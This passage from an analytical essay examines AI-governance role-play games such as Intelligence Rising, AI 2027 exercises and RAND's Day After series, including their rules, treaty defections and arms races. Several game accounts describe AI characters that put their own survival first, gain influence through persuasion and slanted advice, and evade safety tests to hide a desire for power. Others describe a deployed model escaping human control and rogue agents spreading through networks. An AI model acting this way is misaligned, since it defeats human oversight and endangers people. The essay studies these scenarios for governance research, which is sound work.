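Suppose each deployment has a 0.7 probability of being safe, another invented figure. With one deployer, the chance of a good ending is 70%. With two, both deployments have to be safe, so the chance is 0.7², or 49%. With three, it is 0.7³, or 34%. For three deployers to have a 70% chance of a good ending, each deployment would need about an 89% chance of being safe.

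The arithmetic strongly favors a single joint project, and treaties that limit how many teams deploy, but it also shows why players might not agree to either. If a rival is certain to deploy, a team that stays out leaves the world with a 70% chance of avoiding disaster, but it can't win by building the technology. If it deploys too, the world's chance falls to 49%, which is also the team's own chance of winning. A team that cares only about winning will therefore deploy. If a team values its own victory at 1 and disaster at 0, it should hold back only if it values the rival's safe success at more than 0.7, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Under the written victory conditions, that value is 0.

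This result depends largely on two assumptions. Rolling separately for each system treats their safety as independent, but real developers who relied on the same safety research might succeed or fail together. If the three systems were certain to be either all safe or all unsafe, the chance of a good ending would stay at 70% however many teams deployed. The rule also assumes that one unsafe system is enough to spoil the ending, even if there are several safe ones that might contain it. AI researchers disagree about whether safe systems could defend against unsafe ones in this way.

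Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the facilitator typically still makes the final roll even when the parties to a treaty have slowed down, nobody has cheated, and they have verified the system's safety to a very high level of confidence. A better agreement improves the odds, but no governance in the game can guarantee that RTAI will be safe.

### What the designers fix before play

The roster of teams is the most visible thing the designers set in advance. They kept it small because they think very few companies, and the states that directly govern them, have most of the influence over AI. In the game's free-form years they tried other actors, but those that had neither advanced AI research nor the authority to regulate it had few moves and tended not to change the outcome much.

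This finding is weaker than it looks because, in the free-form games, the facilitator decided what a campaign group or a small country could achieve. A facilitator who thought such actors marginal would have produced this result. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a larger game with many more actors would probably be worth running, though they suspect the extra actors might make little difference. Avin and colleagues acknowledged a related limit in 2020, writing that the game shows events from the position of the powerful rather than that of marginalised people.

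A roster can also go out of date. The designers chose Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed the partnership would last. Start-ups appeared only as external shocks, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues later listed as a weakness because small firms were producing some of the best AI systems. The 2025 version partly corrects this by including OpenAI and DeepSeek as teams.

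The designers made technology progress faster than their own median estimates, partly for drama and partly because they wanted players to come away thinking that progress might be faster than they had expected. They also chose the fast pace because Avin and colleagues doubted that they could run a realistic role-play set in the politics of 2050 or 2100. If RTAI arrives within about a decade, the countries, parties and disputes in the game are still mostly the ones that players know. When the designers looked back on games up to 2024, they were surprised to find that the accelerated pace had been closer to reality than their own expectations.

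That is a point in favour of the technology tree, but the pace also limits how much a government can do. In four to six turns, a government gets eight to twelve policy actions, and it needs some of them for elections, the economy and foreign crises. If the same technology took 30 years to arrive and turns still lasted two years, the government would have 30 actions. Any conclusion that regulation can't keep up should therefore be conditional on progress being this fast.

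The last preset is the facilitator. Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran the 43 games, having helped to design the game, and later wrote the paper about them. Between them they had studied the philosophy of science, computer science and the forecasting of transformative AI, which may have prepared them better to rule on a secret training run than on a vote in Congress. They acknowledge that their double role steers the story, both explicitly and implicitly. They differed in how they handled nationalisation and how they judged the safety of an advanced system, and either ruling can decide a game. They also exchanged lessons regularly, so their views were not fully independent.

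Besides judging moves, the facilitator can intervene in the game herself. If all the players stop advancing AI, she can announce that an outside company has made the next breakthrough and published it. Whether a pause among four teams holds back the technology then depends on how fast she thinks the rest of the world is moving. In almost all games, she also gives a team that is about to deploy RTAI the explicit choice to delay, which pushes towards caution, unlike the outside breakthrough.

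Large war games sometimes assign adjudication to a separate group, called a white cell, partly so that players don't suspect the person running the game of bias. This takes more people and preparation than a four-hour exercise usually allows, and if the designers recruited the white cell from their own professional networks, its members would probably share many of the designers' assumptions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop and run their own AI role-plays and compare the lessons. If a treaty collapsed in the same way under facilitators who had never met, it would be much harder to blame the collapse on one person's rulings.

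## Which combinations of governance did 43 games of Intelligence Rising produce?

The best evidence of what Intelligence Rising produces comes from the three people who designed and ran it, because nobody has yet compared games run by facilitators who had never met. Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected these three people's recollections of 43 games, played between September 2020 and July 2024 and totalling almost 200 hours. The governance in these games was too varied for a single axis to represent. However, we can't tell from the study how often each kind occurred, and some of the governance follows fairly directly from the rules.

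### What the facilitators recorded

After a game, the facilitator could fill in a form describing the early, middle, late and end stages and rating how strongly eleven themes had featured, including agreements, military threats and espionage. Facilitators completed the form for 17 of the 43 games (40%) and wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. Much of the evidence was therefore recalled from memory, in some cases nearly four years after the game.

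Alexander Saeri, the one author who wasn't a facilitator, gave each of the three facilitators the forms from his own games. Working alone, each then listed what policymakers should know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines had recurred, and how running the game had changed his views. In a joint session they sorted the answers into clusters, including twelve for the recurring storylines. This is a reasonable way to find patterns that all three had noticed. But no facilitator ran more than 20 of the 43 games, and an arrangement that arose in only one session could easily have been left out, even though such surprises are much of the reason for running role-plays.

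Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't count outcomes. They describe frequencies in words:

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| At least one actor championed AI safety | "almost every game" |
| States raced each other through companies they backed | "most games" |
| States competed directly | "a large minority of games" |
| The parties agreed to slow RTAI or develop it jointly | "the few games" |
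| Someone broke such an agreement | "common" |
| Strong early action on safety gave way to other goals | "sometimes" |
| A team delayed deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns | "no team" |

These words are imprecise. Suppose "the few games" means five, and that somebody defected in four of them. Even if the five were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the rate of defection would run from about 28% to 99%. But the games weren't a random sample, since in at least 25 of the 43, most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

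### One game from start to finish

One session is unusually well documented because Gruetzemacher, who ran it, and several of the players wrote accounts of it. It took place online and is probably the remote training session dated 27 February 2021 in the study. Two people played the United States, and one person each played China, Alphabet and Tencent.

The person playing China had played before and had asked for the role. He expected the others to be kind people who wanted AI to turn out safe, so he planned to look cooperative while secretly building up cyber power. China started with five points of cyber power and the United States with four. He also approached the Tencent player early on, and the two worked together.

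The US team wanted an international institution that would speed up safety research and halt work on more capable systems. It first proposed only a pledge to put all safety results in the public domain. Over about six years of game time, this grew into the "Singapore Agreement", named after the voice channel where the players negotiated. Each government would police its own company, and safety research would be public. The treaty had no arbiter and didn't bind companies outside the game's four teams. The US players thought they had stopped the race until they realised those companies were still advancing. Alphabet and Tencent then spent soft power to persuade them to stop.

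In one draft, China promised not to hack anyone and to give up one point of cyber power. China's player left the line out when he copied the text into a new version, and the US player, who had to sign before the round closed, didn't notice. The talks also stalled for a round after Chinese and American ships sank each other near Taiwan. The facilitator ruled out further AI negotiations until China backed down.

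China then came close to winning the game on cyber power alone. To prevent this, the US players privately told Alphabet that they would ignore its research into autonomous cyber weapons, which the agreement prohibited. Alphabet's player went further and researched human-level decision-making, which left Alphabet one step from AGI. He reasoned that some company would build transformative AI anyway, and that his had the most talent and had done the most safety research. He had wanted to do the research in secret, but he hadn't fully understood how secret moves worked, and everyone saw it. The US team had already used both of its actions for the turn.

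American voters elected a populist president, largely in reaction to the broken agreement. China then spent three points of hard power and seven of cyber power attacking Alphabet's headquarters and servers. China's player had considered only anonymous hacking until the facilitator told him privately that the rest of the world would condone military force. The US team tried to join a Chinese-led coalition for peaceful AI, but a dice roll kept Congress from agreeing. The president launched nuclear weapons at China. Alphabet, down to one unit of talent, tried to build AGI and failed. China won through its cyber lead. It then spent years validating the safety of a CAIS system, deployed it successfully, and used it to impose communist rule on the world.

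A scenario author could have written any one stage of this story, but the whole would be hard to write from a fixed score for cooperation, because the same four actors moved from no treaty to an ambitious one, then to a breach, a war and a world government.

The rules explain some of these moves. The US players gave Alphabet their secret permission because a lasting three-point lead in any power wins the game, and China was close to that lead in cyber power. One US player later wished for a version that everyone could win together. But the missing clause and the misunderstanding between the US team and Alphabet came from the players.

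In Gruetzemacher's summary of the game, Alphabet broke the agreement unilaterally, but the US player remembered allowing part of the breach. Tighter domestic oversight might be the remedy if a company defied its government, as in the facilitator's version, but it wouldn't help much if the government tolerated a limited violation and then lost control of it, as in the player's. A study that relies on facilitators' memories will tend to miss private deals like this.

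### Treaties that some parties keep

Players repeatedly broke treaties in secret. In one of the study's examples, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing the most capable AI until all the safety research is complete, then secretly does the forbidden research. A cooperation axis treats signing a treaty and keeping it as the same thing, so this world has no natural position on it.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues pair most of their findings with a relevant game mechanic, which for broken treaties is the optional defection check. They report that the check usually reveals at least one defection, but they don't report which games used it, so we can't compare defection with and without it.

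"Usually at least one defection" is consistent with each party complying more than four times in five. If four parties each independently keep a treaty with probability 0.84, the chance that all four keep it is 0.84⁴, or about 50%. With 20 signatories at the same rate, the chance falls to about 3%. A treaty that fails whenever anyone cheats is therefore fragile even among fairly honest parties.

Defection has sources other than the check. The American permission in the 2021 game came out of a private conversation between players who were afraid of losing. The defectors also tended to be teams with large research resources, a pattern that doesn't follow from the check. Those teams could gain the most from a secret project.

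The handling of verification is better evidence about the players, because they went against an incentive in the rules. The defection check rewards careful inspections, yet Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that players rarely prioritized auditing the labs. This may be partly because actions are limited, so a government team that arranges inspections can do less about chips or elections. A real government has far more staff, but its leaders' attention is also limited.

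### Who controls the companies?

In the games, the United States and China often had opposite relationships with their companies. A worldwide axis for the strength of regulation would give both countries a single value, and a value at the midpoint would describe neither.

In the Chinese half of this pattern, the state and its company behaved almost as one actor. The players on the two teams spent most of their turns around the same table and planned together, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and hadn't told them to cooperate. The written victory conditions gave a Chinese company no special reason to obey. So this part came from the players, or at least from what they believed about China. (Whether mostly Western players portray China credibly is a question for later.)

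The American half of the finding depends more on the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that outright nationalisation is acceptable in China but not in the West. Their table leaves the relevant mechanic blank, but the example next to it describes extra checks that facilitators impose when the US team tries to nationalise a company. Those checks don't entirely determine the result, since a US team could keep trying or accumulate enough soft power to succeed, but the finding largely restates how the facilitators ruled.

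The same caution applies to a conclusion the paper draws from it, that China generally had more success internally in working towards safe RTAI, largely because its companies were easy to nationalise. China might have lost some of this advantage if the facilitators had tested a Chinese takeover of companies in a similar way, for example by letting Tencent's managers resist or researchers emigrate. The games support the narrower claim that a state which can easily direct its companies will find it easier to coordinate their safety work, but they don't show how easily any real state can direct its companies.

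When an American government did get closer to a company, the result was usually a public-private partnership. In many of these, the company still decided whether to deploy RTAI, while the state kept the hard power to defend the company if necessary. On an axis from private to state control, this would fall somewhere in the middle, as would a partnership in which the company builds the system and the president decides whether to deploy it. A planner would want to separate the two cases, because in the first the government may have to fight a war over a deployment it couldn't veto.

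The starting positions encourage this division of labour, because companies have much of the AI talent and states have the armies. The Defense Production Act, an American law that lets federal agencies take control of a company's operations when national security requires it, very rarely came up. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think companies avoided it because by the late game they had so much money and so much soft power, which a company can use to resist a takeover.

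But nothing in the published rules gives the company the final say over deployment, so the players probably bargained for it. They certainly bargained over other things. American companies often wanted favourable regulation in return for cooperating. In quite a few games they agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources, sometimes in secret, and in others they refused. A grid could include a company that escapes regulation by doing military work only if its author had thought of that trade.

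Where the study describes direct competition between states in "a large minority of games", it uses "nationalisation" to cover both partnerships and complete takeovers, though its table separates the two. The "large minority" therefore doesn't show how often a government actually took over a company, which matters if partnerships tend to leave the company in charge of deployment.

### Companies that preach safety

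Technology companies in the games spent a fair amount of time persuading their own government and the rival superpower's that AI safety mattered, but towards the end they skimped on safety themselves. Those pursuing RTAI either ignored it until the last moment or tried to get governments to pay for it, then hurriedly moved researchers onto the safety technologies that were still missing.

On an axis for corporate restraint, an author would have to choose between scoring what the companies advocated and scoring what they did. A single score for both could not show hypocrisy. An author who noticed this might still leave out hypocritical companies as incoherent, because a company that believes its own warnings ought to act on them.

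The rules encourage this behaviour. A company can talk to a government during the negotiation without assigning any researchers, whereas safety research requires them. If one company publishes a safety technique, its rivals may be able to use it too, so each company would prefer somebody else to do the work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recognise this free-rider problem in their lessons from running the games, and conclude that some actors should contribute even if others take advantage.

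The enthusiasm for safety is harder to explain. In almost every game at least one actor took up the cause, sometimes only midway through. The facilitators suggest that these players may have believed in it or may have cynically sought soft power. Conviction seems likely, since so many players came from the field of AI risk. That makes the later neglect more interesting, because people who already cared about safety still gave it up under competitive pressure. It also makes the early lobbying less informative about real executives, who may not start with the same concerns.

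### Policies and treaties that don't last

Some of the combinations consisted of changes in governance over time. In some games, government teams acted strongly on AI safety early on and then turned to other goals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues infer that real governments might become complacent after a burst of activity, and might return to the subject only after an accident. A scenario that fixed regulation as either strong or weak throughout would miss these changes.

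Each new technology brings new problems, and a government limited to two policy actions per turn can't respond to all of them, so attention to some is likely to fade. The limit doesn't determine which problems the players drop, though. Even when companies were pursuing RTAI or automating jobs on a large scale, some government players still worked on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons.

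Timing may explain part of that. Going by the dates the study lists, 27 of the 43 games took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The facilitators noticed that players' concerns in the first couple of turns tended to be data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, especially in the earlier games. They also found that later participants arrived knowing more about AI risk. So governments in the games may have been slow partly because players in 2021 were responding to the AI issues they had read about. Without separate results for the earlier and later games, it's difficult to tell.

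Elections disrupted policy more abruptly. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the new administration usually broke with the previous strategy, and other states could no longer rely on American agreements. The US team also spent a lot of its time on elections, and sometimes used all its actions in the turn before one to help its party win.

The game holds a presidential election every two turns, so a six-turn game has three. If each had an even chance of changing the party in power, 88% of such games would have at least one change. Any treaty negotiation that lasts six years, as the Singapore Agreement's did, will span at least one presidential election. But no rule obliges a new president to abandon a treaty, so that choice is left to the players. The facilitators report that the effects varied with how players portrayed the new president, and that even American players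 weren't adept at switching from one party's president to the other's.

The direction of the change may be less significant than it looks. All but four of the 43 games took place after Joe Biden became president in January 2021. If those games started with a Democrat in the White House, the first change of party could only be to a Republican, so players would have had far fewer chances to show whether a Democrat would abandon a Republican's agreements.

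Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that races often led to negotiations near the end of the game, particularly when players portrayed American and Chinese leaders more realistically. Under time pressure, the two sides usually failed to find terms that satisfied both. When they did sign a hasty agreement, defections often followed, and the game ended in cyberattacks or fighting. A scenario axis can't represent a government that wants a treaty but starts negotiating too late to get a good one.

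A tabletop exercise is bound to exaggerate this somewhat. The session has to end after about four hours, even if players want another half an hour to discuss inspections. Players also have less reason to keep promises near the end, because the other side will have little or no chance to retaliate. If they expect others to cheat then, they have less reason to cooperate earlier. Real states don't know which turn is the last, but a government that believed a rival's RTAI would give the rival permanent control might think it was in the last turn and behave accordingly.

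The content of these late talks seems more useful than their failure rate. After years of running the games, the three facilitators concluded that if one RTAI system is going to dominate, both sides need an agreement protecting the autonomy of democratic and non-democratic governments alike. Without one, the side that is behind may see deployment as a threat to its existence. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from reaching RTAI. The agreement they have in mind would require the two governments to cooperate closely enough to inspect each other's most sensitive technology while permanently disagreeing about how to govern people. A scenario axis from hostility to harmony would probably exclude that combination.

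### Why would players pause research but never delay deployment?

In the study, imminent safety concerns never led a team to delay deploying RTAI, although facilitators explicitly offered that option in almost all games. This seems to conflict with another finding, that players who decided to pause AI development before reaching AGI or CAIS frequently got better endings.

During an early pause, nobody has a finished system, so each team gives up a chance of winning later, and the others can try to check that it is keeping its word. By the time of deployment, one team has the winning technology and may expect a rival to deploy its own or launch an attack.

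A small model shows how much the rival matters. Suppose a system would be safe with probability s if the team deployed it now, and with a higher probability s′ after another turn of safety work. Suppose also that a rival deploys first with probability q if the team waits, and that this ends the team's chance of winning. A team that cares only about its own victory should wait if

(1 − q) × s′ > s.

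If waiting raises the chance of safety from 60% to 80%, the team should wait only when q, the risk of being overtaken, is below 25%. An early pause with some verification might keep q that low. It will usually be higher in the endgame, when several teams are often one step from RTAI. A team that waits on the last turn may never get to use the safer system.

The 2021 game looks like an exception, because China spent years validating its system before deploying it. The facilitators may not have counted this, perhaps because it was a general precaution rather than a response to an imminent danger. The game still fits the model, because China had already defeated its rivals, so q was close to zero and China lost very little by waiting.

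A later session, outside the 43, had the opposite outcome. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, from August 2025, describes a game in Paris with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. The US team blocked all chip exports to China, and Gruetzemacher, who was moderating, announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Research breakthroughs then brought human-level systems within reach by 2027, in a turn when no team had put any resources into safety. He warned the players that a catastrophe was now a matter of time and that they needed to collaborate. They kept racing, and one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe, which then escaped human control and killed everyone.

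The players chose to deploy against the moderator's advice, but the extinction that followed was decided by adjudication. TIME points out that the game's rules reflect its designers' view that very powerful AI will probably arrive soon and be dangerous, and that the results would have little relation to reality if that view were wrong. A sceptic about AI risk could therefore accept what the Paris game showed about competition but reject its ending.

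The benefits of pausing also need some discounting. Under the rules, a pause gives teams time to complete safety research, which improves the final roll, so the designers assumed that time spent on safety would help. There is also a selection effect. Avin and colleagues noticed in the early structured games that agreements were easier to establish when players leaned towards pro-social strategies, when cooperation started early, or when everyone recognised a common threat. Such groups would probably have had better endings than others even without a pause. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe the pauses as perhaps less realistic. A fairer test would give similar groups the same starting position and require only half of them to pause.

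### What four teams couldn't produce

The choice of teams also ruled out some outcomes, or at least left them to the facilitator. The most striking absence was Taiwan, which had no team, and neither did TSMC, the company that makes the most advanced chips. In about a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and these actions led to the Chinese military seizing TSMC's factories. Without a team, Taiwan couldn't join an agreement or bargain with its chips, for instance by offering them only to countries that accepted inspections.

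Similarly, the standard roster has no international agency with interests of its own. Players could create an inspectorate by treaty, but the facilitator would have to speak for it, so it couldn't turn out to be lazy, ambitious or open to bribery in ways she didn't expect. There was no European Union team, so nobody could test whether EU rules would change what an American company did at home. The public appeared through elections and unrest, which the facilitator adjudicated, so a protest movement couldn't negotiate with a company or split over whether to accept a deal.

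The standard game also has only one company in each country, so an industry can't divide over a law, as it would if one American lab lobbied for a licence that its domestic competitor couldn't afford. Some sessions included more than one US company, and the facilitators saw that two American firms racing each other might neglect safety so badly that China would respond with force.

The designers doubted that extra actors would make much difference, but at least one player wanted a different set. *AGI development role playing game*, a variant inspired by a session of Intelligence Rising, adds the AI alignment community to the usual two governments and two companies. Each group has its own goals, resources and weaknesses. Alignment researchers could then withhold their help from a reckless lab, or disagree with a government about whether a system was safe, without waiting for the facilitator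 to raise these possibilities.

Players also limited the outcomes, often objecting when a game headed towards a future in which one company became rich enough to control everything. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought this might be a realistic judgement about markets or a failure to imagine something unfamiliar, and they cited the East India Company as a precedent for such dominance. Scenario writers exclude futures for the same reasons, but they sometimes list what they discarded. If players talk a facilitator out of a storyline, there may be no record of it.

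## What do other AI simulations fix, and what do they leave to the players?

In Intelligence Rising, teams play two governments and two companies, and the facilitator speaks for everyone else, including any AI system the teams build. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead has a player for the AI systems. RAND has made a game about relations between states, and a much larger series in which all the players advise the same government. The choice of roles affects what the results mean, because players can't bargain with an actor who appears only in the script.

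### A player for the AI

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it developed with the help of roughly 25 tabletop exercises. In the scenario, AI systems become better than the best human researchers at building their successors, and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. Its two endings depend on choices by influential groups such as the American and Chinese governments. Players in the project's exercise start from a similar world and make those choices themselves. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, an appeal for a developer, lists the US president, China and the head of a leading AI company as example roles. It also describes plans for an online version in which language models could play the other characters.

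Steven Adler, who played the AI in one session, describes a dozen people around a conference table. Two played the US president and his chief of staff, and one man represented the whole AI safety field. A facilitator from the project guided the game. Adler began by rolling dice for his character's values, which gave him an AI that had to put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity, though it wasn't evil. Each round lasted 30 minutes and stood for a few months, during which the AI grew more capable at the pace forecast in the scenario.

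In Intelligence Rising, dice decide at the end whether the AI is safe. Here, dice set the AI's values at the start, and the person playing it can then make promises, give slanted advice or bide their time. This raises a fourth question, whether the AI systems follow the rules people set for them, alongside the three about domestic law, treaties and company restraint. Two governments and their companies could comply with a treaty while the AI systems advising them worked to undermine it.

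It is hard to judge how realistic this role is. Adler notes that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's. But the exercise may make AI too powerful in some respects. In another session, the AIs used persuasion to gain influence over the humans well before they were superhuman at it, and a participant wasn't sure that real systems would be so persuasive. Someone has to decide how often an AI adviser gets its way, with little evidence about superhuman advisers.

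The number of AI characters is also an assumption. In that session, about five groups of AIs controlled roughly 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The reasoning was that all the systems in one company's data centres have much the same instructions and work together. If individual users' instructions matter more than the company's, a realistic game would have thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals. A government might then be able to play some of them off against others, which it can't do with a single bloc.

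The facilitator has a lot to settle in a short time. A player of the exercise complained about this in a comment on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer's essay. The player wanted to trust that the simulation would respond accurately to creative strategies, but felt that this depended on how quickly the facilitator could make ad hoc rulings.

### A worried Washington, then a worried Beijing

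Two sessions of the exercise differed in which government took the danger from AI seriously. One participant played in both and wrote about the results.

The first session resembled the project's "Plan A", which Semafor describes as a proposal for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in the most advanced AI research. The game's US government was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

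In the second session, called "Optimal China", China's government was the worried and competent one. It regarded both human extinction and American dominance in AI as unacceptable. The players representing the leading AI companies, the safety community and Europe acted as they expected those groups to act. The AI player drew goals from a range that included both aligned goals (ones humans would endorse) and misaligned ones. This time the AIs won easily.

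The participant's explanation was bargaining power. In the first game, the United States could have kept racing and probably beaten China, so China was happy with almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't back it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second game, China could lead on safety but had nothing to offer an American government and company that didn't care about an AI takeover.

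Much depends on which governments are worried about losing control of AI, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the future is worth 100 points if humans keep control of AI, and nothing if they don't. In a race, the United States would get 90 of those points and China 10. A worried government puts the chance of humans keeping control in a race at 20%, while an unworried one puts it at 90%. If both sides keep to a pause, they remove the danger and can agree in advance how to divide the 100 points.

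| Who is worried | What the US expects from racing | What China expects from racing | US share that both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the US | 20% × 90 = 18 | 90% × 10 = 9 | 18 to 91 |
| Only China | 90% × 90 = 81 | 20% × 10 = 2 | 81 to 98 |

So a deal is possible in both cases, but if only China is worried, it has to settle for between 2 and 19 points. That looks a lot like the American dominance that China's government in the game considered unacceptable. China's starting goals may therefore have contributed to the failure to agree, along with the American lead in computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, thought China could have pushed harder for a deal. China also had very little time, since the game began about nine months before superintelligence.

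Each version was run only once, and more than one thing changed between them. The AI's goals could differ between runs, and a different person might have played China more boldly. Even if humans had the same chance, p, of winning each version, they would win the first and lose the second with probability p(1 − p), which can be as high as 25%. The bargaining argument is more useful than the results because anyone can check it without replaying the game.

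Both sessions are also halfway between a scenario axis and a free game, because the organisers assigned one government an attitude, as a scenario writer would, and left everyone else to respond. In the first session, this nearly determined the outcome, because the US government's role was to lead a pause. That session is better evidence about whether other countries would join an American-led pause than about whether the United States would ever propose one.

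Some of what happened in the second game would be hard to place on any axis. During a power struggle at an American AI company, physical control of the computers became important, as did who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that an AI system receives. The companies mainly tested for flagrant misbehaviour that this AI would have avoided anyway, so they missed its desire for power, and it would have qualified for a licence under a law based on those safety tests.

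At another point, missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres. This made Taiwan, where most new AI chips come from, more important. If Taiwan adds 3% to the world's computing power each month and an attack destroys three quarters of the existing stock, a month of production equals 12% of what remains. So an attack that slows AI down might also give both powers a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan.

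### Changing the roster

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal-protection movement met in Warsaw to play a version of the same exercise. The organisers had run the original once to learn how it worked, then rewritten the scenario. They kept the roles for governments and AI companies and added meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates, funders and the media. The participants played four rounds in three hours.

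The game started in January 2029, with China introducing an AI-controlled system called Golden Wing for farming caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had developed AGI.

The new roles led to kinds of governance that didn't appear in the other games. The US government banned cultivated meat by executive order in the first round, which froze the industry there while it grew in most other places. The European Union blocked Golden Wing chicken on regulatory grounds, and China responded by offering a cage-free version.

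Advocates also organised a strike of vegan employees at an AI company over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked until AGI allowed the company to replace the strikers and the US government ordered it to fire them. The company's restraint depended on its staff's bargaining power and ended when they lost it. An author who scored the company on a scale from reckless to responsible would have had no reason to ask whether it still needed its workers.

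The relationship between the great powers changed much less. The United States tightened its controls on chip exports, a pause agreement soon collapsed, and by the last round the United States and China were close to a world war. According to the organisers, every run ended in escalation between the two countries. The adaptation inherited fast AI progress and a rivalry between two powers from the original, so this result isn't independent support for the idea that competition overwhelms everything else. The organisers also changed the scenario and the participants along with the roster, so we can't attribute the differences to the new roles alone. They later said that in another game they would make players spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race.

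D. Scott Phoenix tried out The Endgame, a simulation for about 40 people, in Berkeley. According to *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, the game originally had an EU team, but its players found little to do, and Phoenix removed it. In the Warsaw game, by contrast, the EU mattered because the scenario included a product that somebody wanted to sell in Europe. An actor that seems marginal in a game about who builds AGI first may matter a great deal in one about who gets to sell products. Before dropping a team that had no good moves, designers should check whether the scenario was the reason.

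The Endgame also had a three-person team called "the Public", which spent two rounds grumbling and then decided to launch some sort of coup against the US government. The game never resolved the coup. Phoenix had set no explicit limits on what a team could do in a turn, so the players depended on him to tell them what was possible.

### A game about states

RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game with a narrower subject. RAND designed Tsunami to explore how the development and deployment of AGI might affect relations between states. In it, national leaders have to bring AGI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural challenges. RAND wanted to learn how nations might behave and how to design such a game.

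Such a game centres on the second column of the three-question table, the agreements that states keep. It is less suited to showing whether a company would defy its own government. If a national leader speaks for a whole country, the leader or the game's rules determine what its companies do. This may be good enough for a treaty that limits what states do with their own weapons. But a cap on training AI models depends much more on private companies, and a government's signature on it means less if nobody plays the firms that would have to comply.

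The number of states also matters. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* suggests that having only the United States and China "perhaps presupposes conflict between them", and prefers a small group of major powers whose alliances can change. Two states have a single relationship, which can only get better or worse. Adding three more creates ten relationships and lets one country leave an agreement while the other four keep it. An axis for global cooperation has the same weakness as a two-state game, since neither can represent a treaty that covers only half the great powers.

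### One government and a script

Of these simulations, RAND's "Day After" games fix the most. They are part of a series on the Infinite Potential platform and use an earlier RAND method. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation, and discuss a crisis in two turns. In the American versions they usually play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in emergencies. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. Experts brief the group, staff papers offer courses of action, and the players recommend what the president should do.

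Nobody plays China, an AI company or the AI. The designers write the second turn in advance, so it happens whatever the players recommended in the first. If a group decides to disconnect the affected data centres, it never learns whether that would have worked. The facilitator makes hardly any rulings, which largely removes the problem of relying on them. Instead, the script contains the designers' beliefs about what AI can do and how a rival would behave, and everyone can at least read them there.

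The script also fixes part of the governance. RAND describes each game as a plausible future in which advances in AGI outpace governance, so a finding that governments in these games were unprepared partly reflects the premise. The players add a list of the things they looked for and couldn't find.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one such crisis. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents were responsible and are spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories.

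The players wanted different things from China depending on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt a move against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help. So whether the world becomes more or less cooperative could depend on how fast investigators can trace an attack, which a planner would probably not think to include on an axis for cooperation.

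In all four runs, players said that cooperation with China would be vital in the second turn, and that a back channel set up beforehand would help. Setting one up is sensible, but the groups' agreement is weak evidence that the two governments would cooperate, because by then the script had given them a common enemy and established that China was not behind the attack.

The gaps in authority are more informative. Players in every run wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted the US government could. The government would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, including foreign ones. It would also rely on network owners for information about what the AI was doing, and most of the experts who could analyse it work in the private sector. When players in two runs considered requiring shutdown switches in advance, they raised concerns about security and civil rights.

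In Intelligence Rising, a government might spend soft power on a shutdown and roll the dice. If the roll succeeded, the players would not have to ask which agency has the power to order one. In a Day After game, they do have to ask, because today's institutions stay as they are. A lawyer can look up the answer afterwards, and may sometimes find that the power exists but nobody in the room knew about it. Of the 50 places in the four runs, current and former government officials filled 17, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

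### What the American advisers recommended

Two other scenarios concern competition with China more directly. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of a scenario in which American intelligence learns that China will spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

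The players who worried most about falling behind wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried most about AI safety were prepared to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. The players also disagreed about how long the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean cutting short the government's normal procedures. Predd and colleagues thus suggest that a belief that AGI is decisive pushes people towards both a harder line abroad and weaker checks at home. A scenario author would probably put these on separate axes, or leave out domestic checks altogether.

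The players wanted a framework for dealing with AI companies. They suggested investing capital, relaxing energy rules and giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. But in the scenario, the company asks the government for help, and no player could refuse an inspection or demand lighter regulation in return, as company players often did in Intelligence Rising. The game therefore shows what officials might offer a company, but not what they would get in exchange.

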